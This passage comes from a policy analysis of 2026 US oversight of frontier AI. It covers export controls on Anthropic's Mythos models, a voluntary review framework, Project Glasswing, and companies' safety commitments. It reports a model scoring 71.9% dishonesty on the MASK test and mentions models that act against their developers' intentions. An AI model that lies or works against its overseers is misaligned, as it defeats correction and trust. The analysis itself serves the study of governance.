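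The worldwide scope of the controls is the hardest part to defend. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis. But that fear does little to justify requiring a licence for a Canadian paralegal, and the firm knows of no precedent for such a requirement. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

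Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible" on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. The lawyers who wrote after reading the letter were more doubtful, but none said the government would certainly have lost. A court might well defer heavily to officials on national security.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

A company that receives such a letter has few procedural protections. BIS doesn't have to publish a proposal or invite comments first. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that BIS also doesn't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, although they review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that there was no interagency review of the Anthropic decision.

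It is unclear whether the Act permits this. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to ask Lutnick whether Commerce had followed a neighbouring subsection, which requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Anthropic had seen the evidence and had a chance to fix the problem.

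Anthropic did have informal warning, since officials had asked it to pause the release, but it got little explanation. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried in News Times, reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties without explaining why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters also obtained the letter and, according to Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026), emphasised the danger of exploitation by Chinese and Russian military intelligence. The two reports are compatible, because Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but did not explain why these two models posed it and GPT-5.5 did not.

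The letter directed Anthropic to apply for a licence through the department's website. Otherwise the requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. The department that imposed the ban therefore also decides on any exception to it. Lutnick published no criteria for granting a licence or lifting the ban, and Anthropic got its models back by negotiating.

### Is this licensing?

For 18 days Anthropic literally needed a licence. The broader argument about de facto licensing is that any American developer with a strong enough model now needs government approval to release it, even though no law requires it.

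The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, concedes that no single step created such a regime. It bases its case on the sequence of events, in which the government punished a company that turned down its request and the next company agreed. Analysts with different politics reached the same conclusion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the result as involuntary licensing whose requirements nobody knows, including the administration. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the limits on GPT-5.6 as proof that officials had not merely singled out Anthropic. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare, still used the label and discussed what the unpublished framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Conner also wrote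 the Center for American Progress article, so the two pieces are not independent.

The best evidence that the review is not fully voluntary comes from Kessler. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next frontier developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the pathway in Trump's order. A framework is hardly voluntary in the ordinary sense if the official in charge of export controls names a penalty for staying out.

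The June actions kept to the letter of the order's disclaimer, which covers only section 3, because Lutnick never relied on that section. The Center for American Progress calls them a "stark contradiction" of the disclaimer, which is too strong as a matter of law. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026), written before the export controls, predicted that courts would block any compulsory scheme that lacked even an arguable basis in a statute. Commerce then offered an arguable one. But keeping to the letter of the disclaimer gives developers little comfort. Tamarack, the invented company that was about to release Juniper, could read section 3 closely and still not know which score, or which phone call from a rival, would prompt a letter.

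*'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) argues that federal purchasing can make the review effectively compulsory, even without threats. An agency buying AI software might first give extra credit to bidders that had been through the review, and later refuse bids from those that hadn't. This is mostly a forecast so far. Tillipman's precedent is FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services that began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and only then became law. The leading developers all want federal business, and a company that never deals with the government directly may still have customers who do. Purchasing requirements would take effect more slowly than an export ban but would be much harder to challenge, because they would consist of thousands of separate contract terms.

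### The case for the government

Officials would describe the same events as an exceptional use of powers they already had. Kessler told the committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, a job he attributed to CAISI. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the flaw. On this account, the government asked first, the company declined, and Commerce imposed export controls, the only quick measure it had, then lifted them after 18 days. OpenAI agreed to what officials asked and launched broadly within two weeks. The Congressional Research Service likewise reads the June order as broadly continuing a voluntary approach.

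Mayer Brown offers a legal version of this reading. It suggests that BIS may have been dealing with the offensive abilities of two particular models, without claiming authority over AI models in general, and that it could still replace its letters with something more carefully drafted.

This explains the treatment of Anthropic better than that of OpenAI. Nobody has accused OpenAI of recklessness over GPT-5.6, and no jailbreak was reported, but the model's launch still waited on the government. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* found no legal basis for the process in those weeks, only official pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying. So in June and July 2026, a developer with a model about as strong as Mythos needed the government's consent in practice. It is harder to say whether this is still true,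 because that may depend on the unpublished framework.

Some critics accept that the government should have been able to stop Fable but object to how it did so. Transformer argued that private companies shouldn't decide what risks society bears and that a licensing regime might be necessary, but called this one arbitrary. It had no agreed threshold or formal testing behind it, and it came after customers had begun to rely on the product. Anthropic's position is close to this. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

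Others think the intervention was wrong in substance as well. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has flaws that need patching, and quotes a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's staff were "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI". If that is right, the ban took a useful tool away from defenders without protecting anyone.

William Reinsch, who once ran export controls at Commerce, is less sure that anyone has the answer. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, he writes that strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers, as happened with night-vision equipment and communications satellites, while loose ones let the technology reach China and Russia. He also doubts that any technical fix is permanent, and Anthropic admits the same about jailbreaks. If every safeguard will eventually fail, a single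 narrow failure is weak grounds for recalling a product, but the safeguards also offer little reassurance about releasing it. The dispute therefore depends on how much harm Fable could do once someone got past its safeguards. The public evidence doesn't settle this, though Anthropic has published more of its case than the government has.

### Why this basis is unstable

Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Trump had campaigned on repealing it and did so in January 2025, which ended the reporting duties. His own order is just as easy to revoke. The 26 June letter was even less secure, because Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time".

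The legal theory could also fail in court. Commerce succeeded in June partly because Anthropic chose to comply. Bove notes that the company had recently filed for a stock market listing, which open hostility with the government could have hindered. A developer with less to lose might go to court. If a judge then held that using a model over the internet is not an export, Commerce would immediately lose Kessler's "tools", possibly during a dispute over a model that was in fact dangerous. Supporters of a strong government power to stop unsafe releases therefore have as much reason to worry about this as opponents do.

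When officials have discretion and publish no criteria, no one can tell a safety decision from a political one. Critics point to Anthropic's quarrel with the Defense Department. Anthropic had refused to let the department use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and the government ordered agencies to stop using its technology. By late June a court had temporarily blocked both measures, according to Tillipman. When the export controls came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut ties with Anthropic. Adam Thierer wrote in the R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026) that the administration's priorities appeared to have shifted to "first and foremost taking down Anthropic".

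OpenAI's case is evidence against the simplest version of this charge, because officials delayed its model too, though it had no such quarrel with the Pentagon. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got a recall with a threat of prosecution. That difference could be because the administration disliked Anthropic or because Anthropic had said no. Both were true, so the comparison can't show which one explains it.

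Favouritism is a risk even if there was none in June. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly approving the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. A less extreme possibility is that the leading developers come to like the arrangement. Just Security's essay on the "chokepoint state" argues that large firms confident of their access to the White House may gain more from influencing how officials use their discretion than from a federal law, while smaller competitors struggle to be heard.

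Commerce could make its policy more predictable without waiting for Congress. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS identify which technical features concern it and publish a control in an existing export category for newly identified items. Every developer would then know roughly what was controlled. Kessler didn't sound keen. Asked at the July hearing whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies more closely before paying for more enforcement, he said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

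## Which safety decisions are left to developers, and why to so few?

Export controls let officials stop a release in an emergency, but judging a model's safety is mostly routine work that involves at least six decisions: which risks count, how much risk is acceptable, which tests to run, who sees the results, whether to release the model, and who gets it first. Developers make all six under their own safety frameworks. The review that Trump set up in June 2026 gives officials a formal role in four, only an advisory role in the release decision, and no role in deciding how much risk is acceptable.

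| Decision | Under a company's safety framework | Under the 2026 US review | Public role in the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which risks count | The developer chooses | Trump chose hacking; the leaked terms refer more loosely to "national security risks" | Formal |
| How much risk is acceptable | The developer sets the thresholds and interprets them | Nobody decides; the NSA director's threshold only determines which models qualify for review | None |
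| Which tests to run | The developer, with any outside testers it invites | Officials design the secret hacking tests; the developer chooses the rest | Formal, for hacking only |
| Who sees the results | The developer decides what to publish | Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Formal, with no duty to tell the public |
| Whether to release the model | The developer | The developer, after hearing from officials | Advisory |
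| Who gets it first | The developer | The developer and officials choose trusted partners together | Formal but shared |

Officials alone can choose the risk and set the threshold, but the rest depends on a developer bringing them a model. Developers also helped write the rules. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs officials to design the framework "with AI developers", and Just Security points out that it mentions no other group. The hospitals and water companies that a hacking model could endanger had no guaranteed part in the design.

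The missing decision about how much risk is acceptable matters because testing cannot settle it. Suppose a test shows that a model can break into a third of the simulated networks it attacks. Whether that is too many depends on how much danger it is fair to impose on other people in return for the model's benefits. Governments usually settle such questions themselves or assign them to a regulator.

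On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company promised to set up internal controls and work with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether those controls are effective, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. A committee of the company's own board would evaluate the auditors' reports, which should leave directors better informed but would keep that evaluation inside the company. Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

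### Mythos and Project Glasswing

Anthropic made all six decisions itself when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the Mythos 5 model that the Commerce Department controlled in June. Staff began using an early version widely on 24 February 2026. Before that, Anthropic held a 24-hour review, its first of this kind, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems, according to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Mythos Preview then proved able to find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not release the model to the public, but would give selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in important software. It called this programme Project Glasswing.

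Anthropic withheld its strongest model because of the danger of hacking, which its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not cover. The company said in a footnote that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. Under the policy, it had assessed four other threats: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, models that act against their developers' intentions, and AI that greatly speeds up research. It concluded that the risk of catastrophe remained low.

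Anthropic had to interpret its own standard on biological weapons. One threshold in its policy covers models that can "significantly help" well-supported teams make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic acknowledged that on a "very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help, because they made people more productive in general. It decided that the policy meant something narrower, judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold, and said it would probably revise the wording. This interpretation is reasonable, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. But the managers of Larkfield, the invented company, did much the same when they decided what "significant help" meant only after seeing their trial results.

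Outside groups, including government organisations, also tested Mythos Preview, and Anthropic took their results into account. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer made the final judgement about how the evidence changed the company's risk assessment. That judgement was harder than for earlier models because Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many of the objective tests. Anthropic therefore relied more on performance trends and on reports from its own staff, which it called "inherently subjective, and not necessarily reliable". It published its findings at length and said in a separate risk update that it would ask internal and external reviewers whether its redactions were appropriate.

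Anthropic also chose who got the model first. *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage credits. These choices are easy to defend on security grounds, since a flaw in Linux or Windows affects an enormous number of machines. But Amazon was also an investor in Anthropic, and the partners would become paying customers once the credits ran out. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic named, and a competing bank that wanted the same early access had nobody to appeal to.

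The government had an interest in the model but no formal part in these choices. On 17 April, Dario Amodei met White House officials while the administration was seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By the end of the month, the White House had told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give access to about 70 more companies, for a total of around 120, as The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported. Officials cited security and a shortage of computing power. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

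On 2 June, the day Trump signed his order, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, roughly twice as many as it had proposed in April. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Anthropic had worked closely with the US government in the meantime, but not whether officials had approved the list. Anthropic explained that it had chosen partners on which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The government has published no comparable criteria for its own trusted partners.

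Some of these choices were properly Anthropic's, since a company can withhold a product without anyone's permission. But when a product could harm people who never bought it, a public authority would ordinarily decide whether it is safe enough to sell, as happens with drugs. A public authority would ordinarily also decide which hospitals, banks and power companies get protection first. Health ministries usually set the order of priority for a scarce vaccine, because someone has to answer to the people who must wait.

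Coordinating the repairs is a third public job, and the government took on part of it in June, when Trump ordered the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. In April, though, no public body was ready to make any of these decisions, so Anthropic couldn't have handed them over. The company suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be ideal for this work.

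### Why so few companies hold these decisions

Cost explains why few companies build frontier models, but it can't explain why those companies also make most of the judgments about safety. Rugaber and colleagues reported that the companies whose leaders met Trump in September were spending hundreds of billions on data centres and other infrastructure. Large aircraft are also expensive to develop, and only a handful of firms make them, but those firms don't certify their own designs unsupervised.

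A better explanation is that developers hold most of the information. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public learned of it. They could also compare versions from different stages of training, including one without safeguards. As models become too capable for the standard tests to measure well, more of the evidence comes from people who use a model every day at work, and before release almost all of those people work for the developer. Even with this information, developers can misjudge a model. Anthropic disclosed that it had found oversights late in its evaluation that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities.

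Duball reports that Trump made a simpler version of this argument in September, when he told reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". It is hard, but UK AISI has tested more than 30 frontier models, so a government that hires enough specialists can do much of this testing.

The United States, by contrast, has been cutting one of the agencies that the order relies on. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The White House proposed cutting CISA's budget by another $700 million. The NSA largely escaped the cuts. The Brennan Center also doubts that the Treasury knows enough about AI to lead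 the effort. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse. An agency with few experts and no new money will tend to accept the developer's tests because it can't run better ones.

Legal exemptions also confine formal responsibility to the leading developers. *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) explains that two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, tie duties to annual revenue of $500 million or more. Amodei supports this because it spares smaller companies that are unlikely to produce frontier models. Frazier notes that start-ups dispute that the exemptions free them from the burden of compliance. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of danger, since a well-funded laboratory can train a strong model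 before it has sold much. Any federal law will need its own coverage threshold.

### How voluntary commitments compare with other forms of oversight

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, April 2026) compared six arrangements and found voluntary commitments the weakest. Rost turned six requirements for legitimate authority from political theory into questions, then rated each arrangement on each question as strong, adequate, strained or failing. The other five were UK AISI, the EU's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices that use AI, algorithms that advise American judges on sentencing, and international nuclear inspections, which people often propose as a model for AI.

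| Requirement | The question, in brief | Voluntary commitments | UK AISI | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Do those in charge give public reasons that affected people could accept? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability | Can an independent body get information, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
| Corrigibility | Can an outside authority correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Failing | Strong |
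| Non-domination | Can affected people challenge the decisions? | Failing | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity | Does authority sit at a level where it can work? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience | Would the arrangement survive the failure of one part? | Failing | Strained | Strained |

Rost based the ratings on public documents and published the indicators for each level, so readers can see where they disagree. But nobody else rated the cases. Rost devised the six requirements in an earlier paper about superintelligent AI and runs an institute that studies the governance of advanced AI. A second rater with different sympathies might well have rated the companies more favorably.

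Some individual ratings are open to challenge. Voluntary commitments score higher than UK AISI on corrigibility, although both concern the same developers' models and neither can force a change. Rost gives developers credit for being able to correct themselves, but concedes that a reviewer could reasonably mark them as failing. The paper also describes self-reporting without external verification as the companies' only form of accountability. That is too strong, because government scientists and private firms do test their models. The accountability rating still holds, because under Rost's indicators accountability fails if any one condition is missing, and no independent body can demand an explanation from the companies and impose consequences.

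The ranking is more reliable than the individual ratings. Voluntary commitments are strained or failing on all six requirements, compared with four for UK AISI, three each for the EU Act and sentencing algorithms, and one for the FDA. A second rater might raise a couple of the failing marks to strained, but voluntary commitments would still rank last.

Rost's explanation for the pattern is much less secure. Rost proposes that oversight gets harder as AI becomes more capable than the people supervising it. But the most capable systems in the sample also have the weakest institutions, and Rost acknowledges that six cases can't separate the two causes. Most of the trend disappears if voluntary commitments are left out. That makes the FDA comparison somewhat encouraging, because a regulator with the power to order recalls did well even though it oversees more than 1,250 AI devices. But most of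 those devices are narrow programs that its staff can still assess.

The paper also predates Trump's order and the export controls. Rost wrote that no institution could compel a frontier developer to withdraw a model, and two months later Commerce compelled one to do so. That might improve the corrigibility rating, but it would do little for legitimacy because Commerce offered so few reasons. Rost also rated the design of institutions, not the quality of their decisions. A company can make a good decision within a badly designed system, and many people thought Anthropic had done so in April, including the independent software developer Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

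### The case for leaving the decisions with developers

Mythos is also the best example for people who would leave these decisions with developers. Anthropic noticed the danger first because it had built the model and was using it. It announced the restriction eight weeks before Trump signed his order and almost four months before officials finished the framework. A statute written in 2025 could easily have left out hacking, as Anthropic's own policy did, but a company can depart from its policy within hours. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the September accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but notes that other questions remain unanswered.

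A developer's speed and knowledge help only if the people who have the knowledge can act on it. According to Duball, The New York Times reported in September that OpenAI staff's concerns about the security of its models had gone unheeded for months before the July attack on Hugging Face. Company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. If that account is right, OpenAI knew enough to be worried and carried on, as one would expect when the people deciding whether to slow down also have a launch to meet. Anthropic had a less clear interest in wider release in April, because a limited launch still brought it publicity and important customers, and a major attack carried out with its model would have been ruinous. Its restraint is therefore only weak evidence of what a developer would do if caution meant losing the market to a rival.

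The small number of firms is a better argument for supervision than for self-regulation. Six company leaders can easily meet, and a single well-staffed office could examine every model their companies release. Both would be much harder with six hundred developers. But this advantage is wasted if the office can't require anything of the companies.

Developers also lack a forum where they have to justify their decisions, as a small dispute about Mythos illustrates. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly deploys" a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. *Anthropic did not publish a risk discussion of Mythos*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that the company had probably published it too late, since its launch partners had the model weeks before the discussion appeared on 7 April. One commenter replied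 that "public deployment" naturally means access for the general public, which Mythos Preview never had. Others answered that Anthropic shouldn't benefit from ambiguity in promises it wrote itself.

Both readings are plausible, and little depended on this deadline. But the argument took place in a comment section, where nobody had the authority to decide which reading was correct or to make Anthropic explain its own. The same would be true of a dispute about whether a model was too dangerous to release. The leading developers don't fully defend this arrangement. An OpenAI executive told Politico, in remarks that Just Security quotes, that the company wanted mandatory evaluations and that no "specific lab should be making that decision unilaterally".

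### Developers outside the arrangement

Any restriction on one company's model helps only until its competitors catch up. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and that some might release them without safeguards against misuse. The six-month mark passed in December 2026.

Suppose that one of those companies is an American start-up with little revenue. It would be exempt from the state-law duties that apply only above $500 million in revenue. Trump's order has the advantage of defining coverage by what a model can do rather than by revenue, so in principle the NSA could find that the start-up's model qualifies for review. But the start-up would have to come forward without knowing the threshold for review. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials could keep the hacking tests classified but publish a rough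 screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The Congressional Research Service also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part or the criteria are too narrow.

If the start-up published its weights, its model would be even harder to control. The government's framework leaves out open models and explicitly says it does not restrict them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Anyone could then run the model on rented computers and train away its refusals, so a list of trusted partners would no longer limit access. The framework has even less influence over Chinese developers, who have little reason to seek Washington's goodwill. "China doesn't care about that," a person familiar with the discussions told Axios.

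There is a good case for not treating every small or open developer as a danger, because most of their models are well behind the frontier and defenders benefit from tools they can inspect and run themselves. Project Glasswing and the government's 30-day review can give defenders only a head start against the few that catch up. The value of that head start depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime. Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, but Anthropic wrote that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. It had chosen about 200 organisations at that point, and estimated that hundreds of thousands would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. In October it opened a wider programme with three levels of access. Security teams can apply, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

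## Have companies kept their voluntary commitments?

Companies have kept many of their voluntary commitments at least in part, especially those about testing models and publishing the results. Their record is worse on promises that could delay or stop a launch. Most of the evidence comes from what companies publish about themselves, since neither of the two broad outside assessments had access to the companies' internal information. The wording of the safety frameworks is firmer evidence, because anyone can compare an old version with a new one.

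### What companies could show for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments to the Biden administration into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each built on a phrase from the original text, and scored all 16 signatories on each. A company got a point only if it had itself published evidence, by 31 December 2024, that it had done what the phrase describes. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. The researchers attributed much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording.

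The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest, with four points (13%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to publish something, so the researchers suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. Some signatories barely develop models of their own, so a promise to guard model weights barely applies to them.

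The commitment to secure model weights got the lowest score of the eight. The average was 17% according to the study's abstract and 23% according to its results. The difference comes from Palantir's score, which is zero in one place and full marks in another. With either score, at least ten of the 16 companies had published nothing that earned a point.

The companies had promised the White House a "robust insider threat detection program" to detect employees trying to steal model weights. For one of the three indicators for this commitment, the researchers looked for published evidence that each company had such a programme covering its main model. Anthropic got the point because its safety policy mentioned an insider risk programme. Amazon didn't, because the researchers found nothing specific to its Nova models. OpenAI didn't get the point either.

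Amazon runs a large cloud business and very probably watches for insider theft, so its zero may only mean that it hadn't written about this in connection with Nova. OpenAI's zero may be out of date. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety report on a coding model, lists insider-risk programmes among the company's protections for model weights. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI built these programmes after 2024 or already had them and only mentioned them later.

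Other scores are too generous. Anthropic received all four points for labelling AI-generated sound and images because it makes no models that produce them. About half the companies seem to have benefited this way, which raises the overall average by roughly four percentage points. OpenAI got full marks for red-teaming based on what it had published. But in July 2024 Transformer cited a Washington Post article in which a whistleblower said that OpenAI had planned the launch party for its GPT-4o model before knowing whether the model was safe. According to that article, OpenAI had rushed the internal testing through in a week. Both accounts can be true, because the indicators measure whether testing took place, not how good it was.

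The share of promises that companies kept could therefore be higher than 53%, because only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything, or lower, because a point required so little. But the study shows that, well over a year after most of the companies had signed, a diligent outsider could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

It also can't show what effect the commitments had. All 16 companies had published what their models could do, but this is good advertising, so they had a reason to do it without a promise to the White House. Only five had published safety evaluations of the kind the commitments describe.

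### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven reviewers grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covers 37 indicators in six areas and uses evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. Institute staff assembled public documents, news reports and benchmark results, and sent each company a 35-question survey, which five answered. Reviewers gave letter grades in the areas they knew, weighting the indicators as they thought best, and the institute averaged the grades. Here are the overall grades and the grades in three of the six areas. "Existential safety" means preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

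| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F |

These grades may be harsh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its worries. A year earlier, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, had called legally binding standards "the only solution" in a Future of Life Institute press release. Some indicators also reflect the institute's own priorities, such as whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence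 until scientists broadly agree it is safe, and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could be careful with its models and still lose marks on both. Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users choose their own safety controls.

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, published a reason for every score. Small changes in grades between editions probably mean little. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, and the reviewers may have lowered its grade partly for that reason.

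The ranking is more convincing than the letter grades because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also led in the White House study, which used different scorers, questions and dates. But both give higher scores to companies that publish a lot. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it had to assume official reports were truthful and often couldn't tell poor transparency from poor practice.

The index's most serious finding, which doesn't depend on its grades, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold.

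### What became of the Seoul promise

At the Seoul summit in 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Outsiders have examined this promise less systematically than the White House commitments. Only one of the AI Safety Index's 37 indicators covers adherence to the Seoul commitments. In 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit research group, rated the risk management of 12 companies and found it weak or very weak at all of them, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter. But these ratings measure the quality of the companies' practices, and a company can keep the Seoul promise with a poor framework.

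Companies have a mixed record even on publishing a framework. xAI produced a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months past its own deadline, according to Gallagher's article *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the watchdog group the Midas Project. Z.ai, which signed in Seoul as Zhipu, its earlier name, still had no published framework in June 2026. The Future of Life Institute was also urging Mistral, another signatory, to publish a full one.

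xAI's August version had a virtue that most frameworks lack, a number. xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test of honesty called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI explained that the limit didn't apply because the model was meant for coding. Gallagher replies that a model working as an agent on someone's software is, if anything, a greater worry. This is about as clear a breach as the public record contains, and it was visible only because xAI had committed itself to a figure. If xAI had promised to avoid "significant" dishonesty, in the manner of the invented company Larkfield, its critics would have had little to point to.

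### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rewrote their frameworks

Anthropic made the strongest early promise. Its original policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic withdrew that promise and replaced the whole policy on 24 February 2026. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 8 July, separates the company's own plans from a more demanding set of recommendations for the entire industry. Anthropic says it will pursue its own plans whatever its rivals do, but it writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

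Anthropic defends this change by arguing that the danger to the public depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company stopped while the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. That may well be right, but Anthropic also acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it withdrew the promise before keeping it had required any sacrifice. In a statement reported by Firstpost, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

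Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for the change. According to Gallagher, he said that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had given in to this pressure. But promises of this kind give the people who run the tests a strong reason to avoid a result that could halt the business. Anthropic responded by softening the consequence of a bad result. It could instead have kept the consequence and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the threshold.

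Critics have sometimes overstated how much Anthropic gave up. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the index's panel, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so", but the text of Anthropic's policy doesn't support that. Whatever its competitors do, the company still commits to maintaining its existing protections against helping people with basic training make known chemical and biological weapons. It also added regular reports on the overall risk from its models, with some outside review. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, according to its change log (Anthropic, 2026). But any company can pause without a policy, and the original promise was valuable because it limited Anthropic's freedom to decide whether to pause.

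Anthropic also made a smaller change to its threshold for new biological weapons. In April, it had to interpret the threshold narrowly to place Claude Mythos Preview below it. In May, it revised the wording so that a model meets the threshold only if it can replace scarce specialists, allowing a well-funded team to complete work that would otherwise require recruiting one of a few hundred people in the world. The new wording is much clearer, and someone could design a test around it. However, the new threshold is also harder for a model to meet, and Anthropic adopted it after building a model that arguably met the old one.

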